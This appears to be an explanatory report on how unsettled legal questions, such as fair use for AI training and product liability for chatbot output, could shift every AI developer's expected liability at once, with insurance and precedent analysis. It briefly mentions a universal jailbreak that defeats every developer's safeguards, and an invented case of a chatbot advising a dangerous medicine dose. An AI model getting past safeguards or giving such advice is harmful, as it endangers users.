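# Pending legal questions that could change every AI developer's liability at once

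## What it means for a legal question to be shared across developers

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harming someone or infringing their rights. Authors and publishers sue companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models over the copying of their works for training, and users or their families sue over injuries that they blame on a chatbot's answers. Much of what decides such a suit is specific to one company, such as which books it copied or which warnings it ignored. Some of it depends on how courts interpret the law, which also affects the company's competitors. If US courts hold that training on copyrighted work without permission falls outside fair use (the copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying), every developer that trained this way can expect to owe more, including those not yet sued.

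A doctrine is a legal rule that courts make, or read into a statute, and then apply across many cases. An unsettled question of doctrine is a shared legal factor when its answer would change the expected liability of many developers in the same period.

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation, called damages. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries it causes, even without proof of carelessness. In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of a large group with the same complaint, so one case can resolve thousands of claims. Many suits end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the claimant drops the case. The two sides negotiate that sum based on what a court would probably have awarded,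 so a change in legal doctrine also changes how much defendants pay in cases that no judge decides.

### The parts of expected liability

Expected liability is the average of the possible costs, each weighted by its probability. In its simplest form it is a product of three terms:

expected liability = number of harms or copied works × chance that a court finds the developer liable × damages per claim

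The economist Patricia Danzon made a slightly finer division after the insurance crises of the 1970s, when premiums for medical malpractice and product liability cover rose by several hundred percent in a single year and commercial insurers left some areas altogether. In *Tort Reform and the Role of Government in Private Insurance Markets*, Danzon (1984) separates the probability of an injury, the probability that the victim files a claim, the probability that the claim leads to an award, and the size of the award. She argues that everything after the injury depends on a "sociolegal climate common to all insureds", and she calls the resulting uncertainty sociolegal risk.

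Suppose developer A's products are involved in 1,000 injuries and developer B's in 100, and a successful claim is worth $200,000. Claimants win 5% of the time under a doctrine that favours developers and 20% of the time under one that favours claimants. A's expected liability is then $10 million under the first doctrine and $40 million under the second, while B's is $1 million and $4 million. A ruling that replaced the first doctrine with the second would quadruple both companies' expected liability, even if neither changed its product or hurt anyone else. The increase would be $30 million for A and $3 million for B.

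The division is less clean in practice. In a negligence case, the chance of losing depends partly on how careful the developer was, and punitive damages, which courts add for reckless disregard, also depend on the developer's conduct. So Danzon's later terms are only partly common to all developers. Legal doctrine can also affect the number of harms, since a developer that expects to pay more per injury has a reason to add safeguards. But safeguards take time to add and can prevent only future injuries, so for harm already done, the ruling changes only how much the developer pays.

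### A factor model

The same idea extends to several legal questions at once:

L_i = Σ_k (b_ik × F_k) + e_i

Developer i's expected liability, L_i, is the sum of b_ik F_k over all unsettled legal questions k, plus a firm-specific part, e_i. F_k is 0 if the courts decide question k in the developers' favour, 1 if they decide against them, and the probability of an adverse decision while the question is open. The coefficient b_ik is the developer's exposure to question k, the amount by which its expected liability rises when F_k goes from 0 to 1. The firm-specific part covers the developer's own conduct, data and products, including the liability it would face even if the courts decided every open question in its favour.

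The example has one legal question. Developer A has e = $10 million and b = $30 million, and developer B has e = $1 million and b = $3 million. At even odds, A's expected liability is $25 million. An adverse ruling raises it by $15 million to $40 million. The increase is only half of b because the estimate already included the other half. If everyone had put the probability of an adverse ruling at 90%, the estimate would have been $37 million and the ruling would have added only $3 million. A ruling that costs developers a lot can therefore change their expected liability very little on the day it arrives.

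Exposures differ, and some are close to zero. A developer that licensed all of its training data has little liability at stake in the fair use question. It might gain commercially if its rivals had to start paying, but that gain would appear in its profits and share price, which L_i does not measure.

Treating each answer as 0 or 1 is a simplification, because courts rarely settle a question so completely. They may limit a ruling to certain facts or disagree with each other for years. Adding the answers together is also a simplification, because it treats the questions as separate when one answer can determine whether another matters. For example, Section 230, a 1996 US provision, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. If a court reads it to block a suit over a chatbot's output, the court may never decide in that suit whether the chatbot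 is a defective product.

### What pooling removes

Insurance shows most clearly why the common part of the model should be treated separately. Developers already hold policies that could cover some of these claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists technology errors-and-omissions cover, which sometimes includes intellectual property violations, and commercial general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage, though insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. An insurer that sells many such policies relies on good luck at one customer to offset bad luck at another, and a common factor weakens that offset.

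Suppose that each policy's loss has variance s², that the losses on any two policies have correlation r, and that the insurer holds n policies. The variance of the average loss per policy is

r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

The formula comes from adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between policies, then dividing by n². Its second part shrinks as the pool grows, but its first part doesn't depend on n, so adding customers doesn't reduce it.

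The figures below are standard deviations of the average loss (the square root of its variance) when s = 100. They are illustrative and do not estimate any real AI portfolio.

| Policies in the pool | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 53 |
| 100 | 10 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 45 |

At a correlation of 0.2, an insurer with 100 policies carries more than four times the risk it would if losses were independent, and expanding to 10,000 policies barely reduces the risk per policy. A single legal question can produce this correlation. In the factor model, r = 0.2 results when every policyholder has an exposure of about 89 to one even-odds question, plus independent firm-specific losses with a standard deviation of about 89. The floor of 45 in the table is half that exposure, because a ruling either way moves the bill that far from its expected value.

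Danzon derived the same kind of floor for malpractice and product liability. The remaining risk grows with the size of the legal shock, the correlation among policyholders and the number of years in which victims may still file claims. It is "independent of the size of the risk pool". She notes that if outcomes were perfectly correlated, insuring everyone would be equivalent to insuring one policyholder. Unsettled doctrine also makes the insurer's data less reliable. Recent policy years have not yet produced all their claims, and older years, whose claims are complete, reflect rules that courts may have since abandoned.

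Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, begins with the extreme case, in which a change in the law triggers every policy at once. An insurer that writes $1 billion of cover against such a change needs the full $1 billion in reserve, even if the chance of the change is only 1%. An insurer that writes $1 billion of car theft cover, on 40,000 cars that each have an independent 1% risk of a $25,000 loss, needs only $12 million. If holding reserves costs 4% a year, the first insurer spends $40 million a year on holding them, on top of $10 million in expected claims, so its premiums must be five times the expected claims. Shavell thinks this largely explains why hardly anyone sells insurance against legal change.

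Ordinary liability insurance is his partial exception. When courts expand malpractice liability, most doctors still face no claim that year, since a doctor must first injure a patient and then lose under the new rule. The ruling raises every doctor's expected cost, but actual losses remain scattered, and the insurer can raise premiums at renewal.

AI developers' legal questions seem to differ in how widely they are shared. Claims over harmful output resemble malpractice claims, in that a ruling matters to a developer only to the extent that its products have injured someone. The question of training on copyrighted work is closer to being fully shared, because many companies have already done the copying and an adverse ruling would create liability for all of it at once. An insurer should therefore expect developers' losses to be more correlated on the copyright question than on the injury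 questions, even if lawyers thought the two equally uncertain.

### Three meanings of "systematic"

Writers on liability often call this sort of risk systematic, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the risk is common to an industry, so one event changes the costs of most firms in it. It can mean that an insurer of that industry cannot diversify the risk away, and this remaining risk is the floor in the pooling formula. In finance, it usually means market beta, which measures how strongly a share's return moves with the whole stock market.

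"Shared legal factor" here means only a legal question that affects the whole industry. Such a question often also creates a risk that an insurer cannot diversify away, but that depends on which policies the insurer holds. An insurer that covers only AI developers cannot remove the risk by covering more of them, whereas one that also insures ships and warehouses can balance it with policies whose losses are unrelated to AI.

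Market beta is further removed from the idea of a shared legal question. After an adverse fair use ruling, developers would owe money to authors, publishers and record companies. An investor with a broad index fund might own shares on both sides of that payment, along with shares in many firms that the ruling does not touch. The ruling could therefore raise every developer's costs and leave the market as a whole about where it was. Beta can even fall, as the tobacco industry's did after a wave of lawsuits, according to *Litigation and the value of tobacco companies* (Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews, 2005). But if a ruling were severe enough to cut AI investment across the economy and pull down share prices generally, the legal question would be systematic in the financial sense as well.

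The distinction affects what anyone should charge for bearing the risk. Danzon explains that under the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of how investors price risk, insurers should add little to the premium for losses unrelated to the market. This holds even if those losses are highly correlated within one line of business, because the insurer's shareholders can diversify by holding other shares. But she also cites evidence that, contrary to the theory, the total variability of a firm's returns affects what it pays for capital. On that evidence, a legal question whose losses are unrelated to the market could still make insurance more expensive.

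### Legal answers and technical failures

Much recent writing on AI insurance concerns a different shared loss, the failure of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot readily price an upstream provider's mistake that hits many customers at once.

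The pooling formula applies to such a failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates increasingly large fleets of AI systems and tracks the average harm per system in the worst outcomes. As the fleet grows, that average falls towards the ordinary expected loss if faults are independent, but levels off above it if there is a common shock. In an illustrative example from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a 1% chance of a provider-wide shock costing $50,000 per customer adds $500 to the expected cost per customer, and the provider cannot diversify that risk within its own customer base.

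*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers might cover AI agents, classes dependence on a few model providers as a single point of failure. It classes shifts in legal doctrine as a correlation, in which one appellate ruling, regulatory action or statute raises the losses of many otherwise independent policyholders.

A faulty model raises expected liability by increasing the number of harms, while a ruling changes what each harm costs. A defect in developer A's model injures A's customers and the people they serve but does not affect developer B, whereas an adverse doctrine applies to both developers. The factor model therefore includes the defect in A's firm-specific term, even though an insurer of A's thousands of business customers would see it as a shock common to its entire portfolio.

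The defences against technical failures and legal rulings also differ. Trout and colleagues observe that most companies building applications on these models keep a second provider in reserve in case one fails, and that developers have patched known exploits quickly. A second provider is of little use against a ruling because the same doctrine applies to it, and engineers cannot fix a ruling with a software patch.

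Some technical failures affect the whole industry. Trout and colleagues give the example of a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on every developer's models. That risk is shared but still technical, because it adds harms without changing the law. One event can also cause losses both through a technical fault and through a change in the law. A widespread fault in one company's model could produce thousands of claims, and the first appellate court to rule on them might settle a liability question that also applies to developers whose own models worked as intended.

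## When one court's ruling changes everyone's liability

A court can order an AI developer to pay a very large sum without changing what its competitors should expect to pay. Another court can award almost nothing and still, through its reading of the law, raise expected liability across the industry. Six questions help to tell such rulings apart:

1. Is the legal question open, or have higher courts already answered it?
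2. Do most developers share the facts on which the answer depends?
3. How many courts must follow the answer?
4. Does the answer apply to things developers have already done?
5. How large are the damages that the answer makes available?
6. Can a developer avoid the liability by contract or by redesigning its product?

A legal question can be a shared factor only if it is open and depends on shared facts, however much money is at stake. The other four tests are matters of degree. In the factor model, the number of courts that must follow an answer affects how far one ruling moves F_k, while past conduct, damages and the means of avoidance affect the size of b_ik.

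A legal question is open as long as well-informed lawyers think a court could realistically adopt either answer, which can be hard to judge. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that long-standing general law, including the law that compensates people for harm, already governs AI. On that view, courts rarely need a new rule for a chatbot. But they still have to decide how an old rule applies to a new product, and that decision can be just as uncertain and costly.

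### From one trial court to the whole country

Federal trial courts in the United States are divided into 94 judicial districts, and twelve regional courts of appeals review their decisions, according to Schafer's (2013) guide for law students, *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority*. The Supreme Court sits above them all.

A district judge's ruling on a legal question decides the case at hand but does not bind other courts, or even the same judge in a later case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

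A published decision by a court of appeals has much more force. It usually comes from a panel of three judges, and it binds later panels of the same court and every district court in its region, or circuit. Only the full court, which rarely sits, or the Supreme Court can overrule it. *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* describes a court's duty to follow its own past decisions as virtually nonexistent in district courts and virtually absolute in courts of appeals.

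Other circuits can disagree, so the same federal statute can mean different things in New York and California for years. A Ninth Circuit ruling may still have a disproportionate effect, because several of the largest AI developers are based in California, where that circuit's decisions bind the federal trial courts, and claimants can often sue a company where it is based.

Every other court must follow the Supreme Court's interpretation of federal law. Copyright is federal law, so one Supreme Court decision could settle a copyright question for every developer in the country.

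Product liability is mostly state law, and each state's highest court, rather than any national court, has the final word on what that state's law requires. Federal courts hear many of these suits because the parties come from different states, but the courts must apply state law. If the state's highest court has not answered a question, federal judges have to predict how it would rule.

A federal court's prediction about state law does not bind the state's own courts. In December 2018 the federal Sixth Circuit held that Tennessee's cap on punitive damages violated the state's constitution. Nearly five years later, according to Koehn Breland (2024), Tennessee state courts were still reducing awards under the cap. The Tennessee Supreme Court had declined a chance to decide the question in the same case, and it later indicated that it would have upheld the cap. In the meantime, the amount a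 defendant owed could depend on whether the claim was in state or federal court.

Instead of guessing how a state's highest court would answer an unsettled question of state law, federal judges can send the question to that court, a step called certification. The Eleventh Circuit sent questions to the Alabama Supreme Court in a suit over a smoker's death. In *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*, a suit against an asbestos manufacturer, a federal appeals court asked the Louisiana Supreme Court whether a manufacturer must pay for a danger it did not know about and could not reasonably have known about. That question would matter to AI developers, since they often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. But Louisiana's answer settles the point only for claims under Louisiana law.

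Suppose a developer would owe $100 million if it lost on a federal question, and the odds are even. An adverse Supreme Court ruling would raise its expected liability from $50 million to $100 million in a single step.

Now suppose that the $100 million depends on a question of state product law and is spread across the states in proportion to the developer's users. The supreme court of a state with 10% of those users rules against developers. Within that state, where the ruling is binding, expected liability rises by only $5 million. If judges in other states find the reasoning persuasive, so that the chance of an adverse answer there rises from 50% to 60%, expected liability rises by another $9 million, and most of the increase comes from courts that are free to ignore the ruling.

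State questions therefore tend to move expected liability in smaller steps, which gives insurers time to adjust premiums between steps. The states may also never agree on an answer. If states with half the users decide against developers and the rest decide in their favour, F_k stays at 0.5 even after every state has ruled.

### Rulings look back, and statutes usually look forward

The rule that judgments apply to past conduct often surprises people outside the law. Shannon (2003), in *The Retroactive and Prospective Application of Judicial Decisions*, quotes Justice Holmes's remark that judicial decisions have worked this way "for near a thousand years". The Supreme Court made some exceptions in the 1960s and 1970s, then largely abandoned them.

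The leading civil case is the US Supreme Court's *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). In 1989 the Court had ruled that Michigan could not tax federal pensions while exempting the pensions of its own employees. Virginia had a similar tax, and 421 federal retirees sued for refunds of earlier years' taxes. Virginia's courts denied the refunds, partly because the 1989 decision was new and applying it to the past would cause hardship.

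The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, all courts must apply that rule in every case still open to ordinary appeal, even if the events came before the ruling. Virginia had not been a party to the Michigan case, but that ruling still applied to taxes Virginia had already collected. Likewise, if an AI developer loses in the Supreme Court on a question of federal law, the ruling also applies to what its competitors have already done, in any case still open to ordinary appeal.

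The Court gave a reason for this in *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994). When it interprets a statute, it explains what the statute has meant since it became law. The ruling therefore changes nothing in legal theory, but in practice it can create a large liability for a company that had followed the prevailing view in good faith.

Even when a ruling applies to past events, claimants generally cannot reopen cases that have a final judgment, and they must still meet filing deadlines. Under Virginia's ordinary three-year limit, for example, the Michigan ruling would have come too late to support refunds of taxes from before 1985. Shannon adds that state courts can set their own rules for state law, and that many, perhaps most, still limit some new rulings to future events. A state supreme court that expanded product liability for AI might therefore spare past sales, although developers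 could not count on it.

Unlike court rulings, new statutes usually don't apply to past conduct. The US Supreme Court considered this issue in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A trial court had found that a co-worker sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf, a machine operator in Texas, but it awarded her nothing. Federal law at the time offered remedies such as back pay but no damages for emotional harm, and the court found that the harassment had not been severe enough to justify her resignation. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that allowed compensatory and punitive damages for such discrimination.

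The Supreme Court held that she could not use it. Unless Congress clearly states otherwise, a new statute does not take away rights that people had when they acted, increase liability for past conduct or add duties to completed transactions. The case also shows why damages need a separate test, because the trial court had already found harassment and the amount she could recover depended entirely on which remedies the law allowed.

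Congress can pass laws that apply to past conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation*, a guide updated in September 2026, explains that a retroactive civil law generally needs only a legitimate purpose and a rational means of achieving it. Laws that reach back a year or two rarely raise constitutional problems. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law as applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965, and a majority of the justices considered the law's 35-year reach excessive. Congress also cannot order federal courts to reopen final judgments.

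A court ruling could make an AI developer liable for a model already on the market. Suppose a company trained a model in 2024 and the Supreme Court holds in 2028 that the company's method of copying infringed copyright. The company may owe money for the 2024 copying, subject to filing deadlines, even if no court had ruled on the method at the time. If Congress instead banned the method in 2028, the ban would normally cover only later training.

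A model that remains on sale is harder to classify, because its training is over but each sale or answer is a new act. Shannon cites Justice Scalia's view that courts should look at the activity the rule regulates. Under that approach, a statute about training would not affect the old model, but a statute about supplying models to the public would apply to it from the day the statute took effect.

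Developers who lost in court could ask Congress to reverse the result. *Rivers* cites a count of about ten overridden Supreme Court decisions per two-year Congress between 1967 and 1990. But the Court held in the same case that a statute meant to undo one of its decisions still applies only to later conduct, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. By the same reasoning, a law that made unlicensed training legal would protect future models but leave authors' existing claims in place, unless it explicitly covered past training. If it did, authors could argue that Congress had taken their property without compensation.

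### Contracts and redesign

New safeguards and newly licensed training data reduce only future liability. Contracts can also limit liability for past conduct, but only towards people who agreed to them. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, software companies disclaim nearly all liability in the terms that users accept. Courts once enforced similar disclaimers for physical products but later stopped, so an AI developer's terms may not hold either. Even a valid disclaimer doesn't bind third parties, as a reader of the newsletter pointed out in a comment. Third parties include a pedestrian injured by an AI system and an author who never dealt with the company whose model was trained on her book.

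A developer that agrees by contract to cover its business customers' legal costs, as cloud computing companies often do, takes on their liability from an adverse ruling as well as its own.

### How a ruling spreads where it does not bind

A court decision can change what other defendants pay even if it isn't binding in their cases. For example, if a judge refuses to dismiss a new kind of claim, lawyers elsewhere can copy the argument and the judge's reasoning into their own complaints, and they no longer have to persuade a court to be the first to accept it. The defendants then face higher legal costs and more pressure to settle, even if they would eventually have won.

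Judges also draw on Restatements, summaries of state law published by the American Law Institute, a private body. Restatements are not law, but Hyperdimensional observes that courts often treat them almost as if they were. The institute's 1998 volume moved claims over a product's design away from strict liability and towards weighing the product's risks against its benefits. A future volume on AI could make state courts' decisions more alike without binding any court.

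Class actions and coordinated proceedings let one ruling affect many claims. To certify a class, a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common. That is easier when a developer copied thousands of books in the same way than when thousands of users suffered different injuries. *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)* (Song, 2025) explains that causation and defences in mass torts vary from plaintiff to plaintiff, which prevents certification, so these cases usually end in a mass settlement.

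That settlement usually comes through multidistrict litigation, in which a panel of federal judges sends similar suits from around the country to one judge for the stages before trial. That judge's ruling on a common legal question can apply to every suit in the group. If the suits name several developers, a single trial judge can change the legal position of all of them, even if no appeals court has ruled.

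Lawyers then often try a few sample cases, known as bellwether trials, to learn what the rest are worth. A law review note, *Selective Settlement and the Integrity of the Bellwether Process*, describes how this worked for Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. After six sample cases in the federal proceeding went to a verdict, Merck settled roughly 27,000 claims for $4.85 billion, an average of about $180,000 each. The verdicts set no precedent, but they gave both sides an estimate of how further trials would turn out.

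Authors who sue one AI developer can cite the price per book that another paid in a published settlement. The comparison is weaker if the two companies acted differently, and a defendant that sourced its data more lawfully will argue that it should pay less.

### How the spread stops

Even a binding decision may cover less than its wording suggests. Schafer separates a court's holding, the reasoning necessary to decide the case, from its other remarks, called dicta, which bind nobody. In a 1974 libel case, for example, the Supreme Court wrote that there is "no such thing as a false idea" under the First Amendment. But the case was about false facts, and in 1990 the Court declined to read that sentence as protecting everything a speaker might label an opinion.

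Later courts can also distinguish a precedent by finding that its facts differ in an important way from those of the case before them. The Third Circuit allowed for this in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), when it ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material but treated generative AI separately. A ruling about a developer that downloaded pirated books may not cover one that bought and scanned them. So the developers a ruling affects can depend on which facts the court emphasises, and nobody knows that until the opinion is published.

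A settlement stops a ruling from spreading to other developers by ending the case before an appeals court can decide it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for instance, left other courts with no appellate decision to follow, though other authors can cite the amount. In the factor model, the settling developer has paid to resolve its own liability, but F_k remains open for everyone else.

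Defendants can also use settlements to control which cases produce public results. In the litigation over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, the two sides chose six sample cases. As *Selective Settlement and the Integrity of the Bellwether Process* recounts, three ended in confidential settlements, the claimants abandoned two, and one reached a verdict, for GM. A second group of six had produced only one trial by the time that paper was published, and GM won that as well. The public could see that GM had won both trials but could learn little from that about the cases it had paid to settle. Claimants' lawyers have incentives to try their strongest cases first, according to Stanford Law School's *Bellwether Trials*, so a run of large verdicts can also be misleading.

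AI developers also can't control one another's cases. A developer with weak facts may refuse to settle, lose on appeal and leave the industry with a broad adverse rule. Its competitors can file briefs in support, but they can't make it settle.

### Two invented cases

In the first case, a novelist named Marlow sues Tessera, an AI developer. She argues that Tessera's trained model is itself a copy of her book, because it can reproduce long passages. A federal appeals court agrees, and she receives $5,000.

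In the second case, managers at another developer, Halden, turn off a safety filter for three weeks to save money, although their engineers warn them not to. During that time, Halden's chatbot tells a user named Reyes to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. A jury finds Halden negligent and awards $80 million, most of it in punitive damages.

| Test | Marlow v. Tessera | Reyes v. Halden |
|---|---|---|
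| Is the question open? | Yes, no appeals court had ruled on it | No, ignoring known dangers is ordinary negligence |
| Do developers share the facts? | Many have models that can reproduce passages | Only Halden turned off its filter |
| How many courts must follow? | All federal trial courts in the circuit | None |
| Does it reach past conduct? | Yes, including models already released | Yes, but only Halden's |
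| How large are the damages? | Small per book, across a great many books | Large, for one injury |
| Can developers avoid it? | Only for future models, and not by contract with authors | Yes, by leaving the filter on |

The award against Halden is 16,000 times the size of Marlow's, but it gives a careful competitor less reason to revise its estimates than the ruling in Marlow's case does. Suppose the competitor's model can reproduce passages from 200,000 books and the copyright owners could claim $5,000 per book, for a total exposure of $1 billion. If the Marlow ruling raises the competitor's chance of losing from 50% to 80%, its expected liability rises by $300 million, even though nobody has sued it.

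An appeal could change how many developers either case affects. Halden might argue that a developer owes its users no duty of care for what a chatbot writes. If the state's supreme court took up that argument and rejected it, the decision would settle the question for every developer with users in the state, though only Halden would owe the $80 million. A later panel might narrow the Marlow ruling by stressing that Tessera had accidentally trained on her book hundreds of times. Developers that had removed duplicates from their data could then argue that the decision did not apply to them.

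## Whether training on copyrighted work is fair use

To train a language model, a developer copies and stores books, articles and web pages, then runs them through the model while software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. US copyright law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work, so a developer that copies without permission needs an exception. Nearly all such developers rely on fair use.

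The Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copied work. Novels get more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The Act doesn't say how much weight each factor gets, and the developer has to prove the defence. The first and fourth factors usually decide cases. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character and does more than replace the original. Google won on this factor in 2015 after scanning millions of library books, because its search tool showed readers where a phrase appeared without letting them read the whole book. The Supreme Court made the test harder to meet in 2023. Andy Warhol's foundation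 had licensed his portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, and the Court held that Warhol's new style did not make that use transformative, because the photograph he worked from could have served the same purpose.

Judges in the AI cases disagree about how to describe the purpose of training and about which losses count as market harm.

### Training and the source of the copies

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on whether developers could train large language models on books without permission. Both found the training transformative and ruled for the developer on that point, but they agreed on little else.

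In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. He ruled that the training was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic used the books to train its models to produce new text, and he noted that the authors did not claim Claude had given users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the printed books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed.

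Alsup did not extend that reasoning to the pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded them to build a permanent library, and it kept books it had decided not to train on. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies, and Anthropic settled before it began.

In the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta, which had also downloaded books from pirate collections to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria declined to treat the downloading as a separate use, because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them. He thought piracy could still count against a developer, for instance if its downloads had helped the pirate sites, but the authors had no evidence of that. Meta won on the training claim. The authors' separate claim that Meta had passed copies of books to other people while downloading them over a file-sharing network remained.

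If the training was fair use, a developer that trained on pirated books could owe nothing for downloading them under Chhabria's approach, but under Alsup's it could owe damages for every eligible book in its library. Both rulings came from trial courts, so neither binds other courts.

### Lost licence fees and diluted markets

The simplest market harm is substitution, where people read a model's output instead of buying the book. The plaintiffs in Kadrey could not show much of it, because in tests Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. Authors have therefore relied on two other kinds of harm.

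Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the claim that training without permission harms authors by depriving them of licence fees. The objection to this claim is that it is circular. Authors lose a fee only if developers needed permission, and whether they did is what the court has to decide.

The argument has more support in New York. In 1994 the federal appeals court there, the Second Circuit, ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost fees partly because a clearing house already sold licences for such copying. To avoid circular reasoning, it considered only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, each training licence a developer signs makes it harder to deny that a market exists, and OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. The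 Association of American Publishers (2025) told the Third Circuit that a market for training licences exists and is growing. Developers can answer that companies also pay for quick access to clean data, or to avoid a lawsuit, so a payment doesn't prove that the law required one.

The other harm is dilution, which Chhabria described at length in *Kadrey*. A model trained on novels can produce new ones in minutes. If readers buy some of them, human authors sell fewer books, even if none of the new novels copies a sentence from theirs. Chhabria thought dilution could defeat fair use in many cases, and that it would hurt little-known writers more than famous ones. Meta won because the plaintiffs barely raised the point and offered no meaningful evidence.

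Alsup had rejected the same complaint two days earlier. He compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because teaching children does not allow one person to produce countless competing works with very little effort.

The Act gives dilution some support, because it refers to the effect of the use on the potential market for the work and does not require the harm to come through copies. The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a May 2025 report. But copyright has never given a novelist control over a genre. Anyone may read a hundred romances and write another, and under the dilution theory, sales lost to such lawful books would count as harm from copying.

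Causation is also difficult to prove, because a model trained on every romance except the claimant's would dilute her market about as much as one that included it. Courts can partly avoid this problem because the Supreme Court has said that judges should consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. They would then compare a market in which every developer trains without permission to one in which none does. A claimant would still need evidence that machine-written books displace sales in her part of the market, and that evidence may be weak for some kinds of writing and strong for others.

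### What the Third Circuit decided

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much simpler product, a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It was built by a start-up called ROSS Intelligence. Anyone may freely copy court opinions, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, has copyright in its headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write of the legal points in each opinion.

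ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". As Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. ROSS advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to ROSS. The company closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

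At the oral argument in June 2026, ROSS's lawyer told the judges that the trial court's decision "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves saw the dispute more narrowly, as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". On 29 September 2026 she and two colleagues upheld a judgment covering 2,243 headnotes, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair.

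ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only public court opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges accepted that using headnotes inside a training process was arguably a little different from showing them to lawyers. But both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

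The court also distinguished the cases on which ROSS relied. Google's book search could send readers to the books, while ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. In older software cases, judges had allowed programmers to copy code when that was necessary to make programs work together. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, but it used headnotes because that was easier.

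The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, since headnotes are largely factual. The third went against ROSS because it had not needed to copy any headnotes, even though it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million. The trial judge had decided the third factor in ROSS's favour in 2025, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (2025). A developer of generative models may have a better argument that it needed to copy, since a model cannot learn how people write without examples of their writing. Copyright owners would reply that the developer could have used older books whose copyright has expired, or paid for newer ones.

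On market harm, the trial judge had found two affected markets, legal research and "data to train legal AIs", as quoted by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Thomson Reuters (2025) argued in its appeal brief that ROSS had created a substitute for Westlaw, harmed its market for training material and inhibited the licensing of its content. ROSS Intelligence (2025) denied harm to any existing or potential market for headnotes. But according to the law firm Sterne Kessler, ROSS's lawyer conceded at the argument that the two products were the same to a user "at some level".

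According to Brinsa, Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court also found a rapidly developing market for headnotes as training text, and thought the absence of licences to outsiders did not disprove it. That finding would fit the facts, since Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train its own AI search function.

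Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That goes well beyond the holding as Montgomery-Reeves states it, which rests on direct competition and a highly similar purpose. ROSS was building a substitute, so the Third Circuit did not need to decide whether lost licence fees alone could defeat fair use when a product is not a substitute. Mills also writes that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*, a case from another circuit, so the article is an unreliable guide to the decision.

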